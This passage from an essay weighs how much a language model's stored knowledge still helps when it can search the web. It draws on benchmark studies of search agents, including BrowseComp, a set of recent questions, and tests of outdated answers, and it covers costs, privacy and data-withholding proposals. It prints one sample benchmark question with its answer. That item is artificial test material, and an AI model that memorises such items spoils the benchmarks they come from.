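These figures overstate what a user would get from one attempt. A question counted as answered if the model was right in at least one of four attempts, so MiniMax's average on a single attempt could have been anywhere from 11% to 44.5%. Even 11% is high for questions that are supposed to require long searches.

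In their next experiment, Fan and colleagues restored the tools and used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. They removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones.

| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
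| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| **Average** | **26.1%** | **6.2%** |

All six models did worse with this kind of search than with no search. The misleading documents may have led them away from right answers. The models may also have dropped guesses they could not confirm, which is often sensible because a true answer on the open web usually has a page to support it. In either case, a stored answer was often useful only if the agent could find a page that confirmed it.

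Fan and colleagues then traced where the agents' queries came from. For every model they examined, more than half the queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. The share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

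Fan and colleagues call this pattern "Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence" and treat it as a failure, because an agent that only checks its own guesses is poor at discovering anything new. But the pattern is also evidence that stored knowledge helps agents search. A model that can think of a likely school can look it up by name instead of searching with a vague description. Some of the guesses may have come from reasoning about the clues rather than from memory, though, and tracing the queries can't show which ones did.

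### Questions about the last 90 days

To test search without stored answers, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that each depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. They took the facts from databases of news, films, video games, sports matches, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. One question asks for the name of a software product with a newly disclosed vulnerability. The clues are that its name relates to labour and that its Canadian developer is named partly after a nest-building bird. (The answer is WorkTime.)

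Three people tried each question, and the researchers discarded it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. A separate group then solved 31% of the questions that remained, almost the same as on BrowseComp. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The next table shows average scores with search:

| | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
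| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 64.4% | 35.9% |
| People with web search | 30% | 31% |

According to the paper's summary, scores fell by 25 to 40 points, but in its detailed results they fell by 13.8 to 35.8, with an average of 28.6. The ranking also changed. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 models but scored higher than five of the others on the recent questions.

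The average agent outscored the human searchers by about 34 points on BrowseComp but by about 5 on the recent questions, although people found the two sets equally hard. This is the best evidence that stored knowledge accounts for much of a search agent's advantage over a person with a search engine.

Stored knowledge probably doesn't account for all 29 points of the difference. Leaked answers could have raised the BrowseComp scores, and very recent pages may be harder for an agent's tools to find or open. If stored answers explained the whole difference, models that had stored more of them should have lost more. But MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 lost similar amounts, 32.4 and 30.1 points, even though MiniMax had answered more than twice as many BrowseComp questions without tools. General background knowledge may matter more than remembering the exact answer, since an agent that knows an industry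 or a sport has a better idea of where to look.

### Agents that do not check

Stored knowledge can also make an agent worse by supplying an outdated answer that the agent doesn't check. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BLINDTOCHANGE*, tested this with direct and indirect questions about people who had recently died or left office. One was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026. The direct question was whether he was alive. The indirect one was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword for a book, and it didn't mention him.

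At high reasoning effort, most agents answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. When agents used their developers' own search tools, accuracy was typically 27.5 percentage points lower on the indirect questions, because the agents recommended people who had died. At low effort, the typical gap was 40.5 points. Gaps were smaller for people who had left office, perhaps because models more often check whether someone still holds a post than whether they are alive.

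Most of these failures happened because the agent never searched. With a shared search tool, Claude Opus 4.7 made no searches for 23% of the indirect questions about deaths, even at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time. GPT-5.4 used search on nearly all of these questions and scored 94.5%, so the weakness isn't inherent in search agents.

Phukan and colleagues made these questions difficult on purpose. They kept a question for a given model only if, without search, that model had all three times recommended the person who had died or left. The results therefore measure how agents behave when their stored knowledge is wrong, not how often it is wrong.

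An agent that does search may not read what it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed since their training. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. It made one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It then confirmed the claim, though Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss five months earlier.

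With OpenAI's own search tool, Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of the cases where it searched. Across seven model set-ups that used the same list of results, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model had read only the short extracts in the list, compared with 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited it. Models may have opened pages more often for some kinds of question than for others, so reading the page may not explain all of the difference.

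A separate test is better evidence that reading matters. The model gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about footballers and other athletes when it had to find the right page itself. It accepted none when Walters and colleagues put the same page directly in its input. A much smaller model, qwen3-8b, still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its input. In some of these failures, the new club ranked above the old one partway through the model's calculation, but the old club ranked higher by the time the model answered.

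Overall, though, search worked well. The models answered 86–95% of direct questions correctly. A model with 20 billion parameters scored highest, at 95.4%, while a version with six times as many parameters scored 92.4%. Every model received the same search results, which always included the right page, so a larger store of knowledge made no visible difference on direct questions.

### How much search narrows the gap between models

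Kale (2026), in *Look It Up*, gave models 783 questions about older facts, with and without web search. The results form two approximate versions of the two-by-two design:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% |

Search raised GPT-5's score from 75.5 to 90.7 and GPT-5-mini's from 52.3 to 84.6, so GPT-5's lead shrank by 17.1 points, from 23.2 to 6.1. This makes stored knowledge and search clear substitutes on these questions. The gap between the two Claude models shrank by 19.6 points. GPT-5-mini with search also beat GPT-5 without it.

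Kale chose questions whose answers appear in the first one or two results of an ordinary search. GPT-5 was also close to the maximum score, which limited how much it could gain. The differences between models remain much larger on expert questions, which are harder.

Jin and colleagues chose expert questions that leading models had failed. Web search raised scores on these questions by only 1.5 to 5.2 points, even though the models could search as often as they liked. A run with search cost about four times as much as one without. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.2% without search, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with search (52.5%) and higher than GPT-5.4 (50.3%) and GPT-5.2 (43.7%) with search. Each question requires the model to judge several statements together, so looking up one of them may not be enough.

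Results on Humanity's Last Exam follow a similar pattern. According to R&D World, Claude Mythos 5 led GPT-5.5 by 17.6 points without tools and 12.3 points with them. Mythos 5 also scored higher without tools (59.0%) than GPT-5.5 did with them (52.2%).

The stronger models may also reason better, so neither test shows that they did better because of their stored facts. But giving two models access to the web doesn't make them equally good at expert questions.

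### The case that stored knowledge gives no lasting advantage

Altman's view is about what a single AI system needs. It can be extended into an argument about competition between people, companies or countries:

1. Everyone's agents can reach the same web.
2. An agent can find a fact when it needs it, so there is no benefit in having stored the fact beforehand.
3. Reading is cheap, so an agent can make up for missing background by reading more.
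4. A model with broader stored knowledge therefore gives its user no lasting advantage.

Agents can search roughly the same public web pages, but some search them better than others. Kale also tested 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. With their developers' own search tools and at most two searches, the models scored 61–71%. With an external system based on Google Search, the same models scored 85–91%. Most of the failures with the developers' tools came from poor queries or a poor choice of sources. OpenRouter, which provides access to many companies' models, also compares search providers on BrowseComp. Its best result was 89.0%, for Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns. An advantage from better search is unlikely to last, though, because a rival can usually buy the same service.

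Private collections are a more durable exception. A hospital's records, a manufacturer's test results and a law firm's old contracts are not on the web, so an agent with permission to read them has an advantage over one without it. That advantage belongs to whoever controls the documents, and a model with broad stored knowledge doesn't have it unless its developer trained on those documents. Anthropic's scanned books are closer to such a case, because an agent on the open web can't read most of them in full, but competitors can pay to use the same model.

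Agents are good at finding facts when they need them for direct questions, but not for indirect ones. Phukan and colleagues suggest telling agents to verify everything an answer depends on, but point out that the number of checks grows quickly. For example, an agent recommending a speaker has to check that the person is alive, available and still in the relevant job. If the candidate fails a check, the agent has to check a replacement too.

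They argue that stored knowledge could reduce this work even when it is incomplete. For example, stored knowledge that an election is approaching could prompt a model to search for who won. The earlier distinction between access and awareness in human searchers therefore also applies to models.

Having a model read a source is cheap compared with paying a person, but expensive compared with having the model answer from memory. A textbook of 200,000 words is about 270,000 tokens, which costs about $2.70 to read at GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens. If the model already knows the subject, the input for a short question costs a fraction of a cent. Otherwise, it has to read the book again for each new task, at full price unless the developer offers a discount for reusing the same text.

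Hard searches use many more tokens. Claude Opus 5 could use up to 10 million tokens on each BrowseComp question. Using all of them would cost at least $50 at the listed price of $5 per million input tokens, before any such discount. That is less than many experts would charge for two hours of work, but too much for everyday questions.

Searching also takes time. In Chen and colleagues' training runs, an agent waited an average of 186 seconds per attempt for results from the live web. When they replaced the web with a local collection of documents, the wait fell to 0.8 seconds and the total search bill fell from $4,548 to $17.52. Agents trained on the local collection did as well on the live web as agents trained on the live web itself. A local collection can therefore provide much of the speed of stored knowledge without storing the facts in the model's parameters.

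### A model with no stored facts and perfect search

A hypothetical model reasons as well as today's best models but knows no facts beyond the meanings of words. Its search tool immediately returns the most useful page for any query, at no cost.

If a user asks who runs PayPal, this model does at least as well as any other, and it has the advantage that it has no former chief executive's name stored. It also couldn't recommend Tony Hoare from memory. It would have to search for suitable computer scientists, and the search would probably turn up his death.

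The landlord who wants a letter requesting a deposit is a harder case, because the request doesn't mention deposit protection. A model that reasons well could still routinely run general searches, such as for the rules on deposits in England, and a perfect search tool would return the answer. Routine searches of this kind can therefore replace a lot of stored knowledge.

Search works less well when the important fact is several steps away from the question. Phukan and colleagues imagine someone who asks where to go on safari next month. A drought has driven the animals away from a popular reserve, but it is still open. An agent that checks only whether the reserve is open will recommend it. A model that already knows about the drought can easily work out that sightings will be poor, but one that doesn't has to think of everything that could spoil a safari and search for each possibility.

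Since its searches are free, the model could try a very large number of them. One ranking of possible links to Raynaud's syndrome put fish oil in 1,025th place. An agent that needed a minute to assess each candidate would reach fish oil after about 17 hours, and 100 agents would reach it in about ten minutes. They would find the articles without Swanson's insight about where to look. But to recognise that fish oil was more promising than the thousand candidates before it, they would first have to read a good deal of physiology.

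If web search were free, instant and never failed, a model's stored facts would add almost nothing for direct questions. They would add more for open-ended ones, because they shorten the list of things to check. Real searches cost money, take time and sometimes fail, so stored facts are more useful in practice.

### A knowledgeable model with no network

A model with broad stored knowledge but no network connection, such as one on a ship, in a remote clinic or in a secure laboratory, would keep most of its ability on established subjects and lose nearly all of it on recent ones. GPT-5 would score about 76% instead of 91% on older facts, and Mythos 5 would score 59.0% instead of 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam. On obscure events of the past 90 days, the models in Fan and colleagues' experiment would score less than 2%.

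This is a very large advantage over a person who also has no network. But a rival could bring documents. The 20-billion-token library that Singh and colleagues used is less than 85 gigabytes, so it fits on a laptop along with a small model to read it. However, the owner would have to choose the documents in advance. Leading models train on about 750 times as much text, which is more likely to cover a problem that nobody expected.

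Some people may also choose not to search the web because other companies can see what they look up. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the agents sent their queries to one outside company and their page requests to another. A drug company looking up an unusual compound may not want either of them to know. A question answered from stored knowledge never reaches a search engine, but the developer of a hosted chatbot can still keep a record of the conversation. To keep the question from both the search engine and the developer, the user has to run the model on their own computers.

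Manheim proposes that developers leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data. A determined person could still look the material up, or have an agent do it, but the search would take time and create records that investigators might later find. A model with the same knowledge running on a private computer would create no such records. Leaving the material out could therefore offer some protection even if every fact were online, though less if the person could download the documents in bulk and search them privately.

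### An advantage over whom?

The argument that stored knowledge gives no lasting advantage mixes up two comparisons, one between a person with an agent and a person with only a search engine, and the other between two people with agents.

Today's best agents answer more than 90% of BrowseComp questions, while people who spend hours using a search engine answer 30%. Agents had a much smaller lead in the experiment on recent questions, which suggests that a lot of their advantage depends on stored knowledge, although those agents were weaker than today's.

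If two people have the same agent, its stored knowledge gives neither an advantage over the other. The same is true of its reasoning and search tool. This doesn't show that stored knowledge has become unimportant, because even a valuable resource can't put anyone ahead when everyone has it. If one person switched to a model that knew much less, that person could fall behind.

The advantage a person gains over others by using a better agent depends on the task and on how quickly rivals catch up. A cheap model with search is already close to an expensive one for facts that are easy to look up. Stronger models keep a clear lead on expert questions, and a company can reserve that lead for its partners by restricting access to its best model. Such leads may be short, however. Kimi K3, whose parameters anyone can download, scored 91.2% on BrowseComp in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 0.3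 points more seven weeks later.
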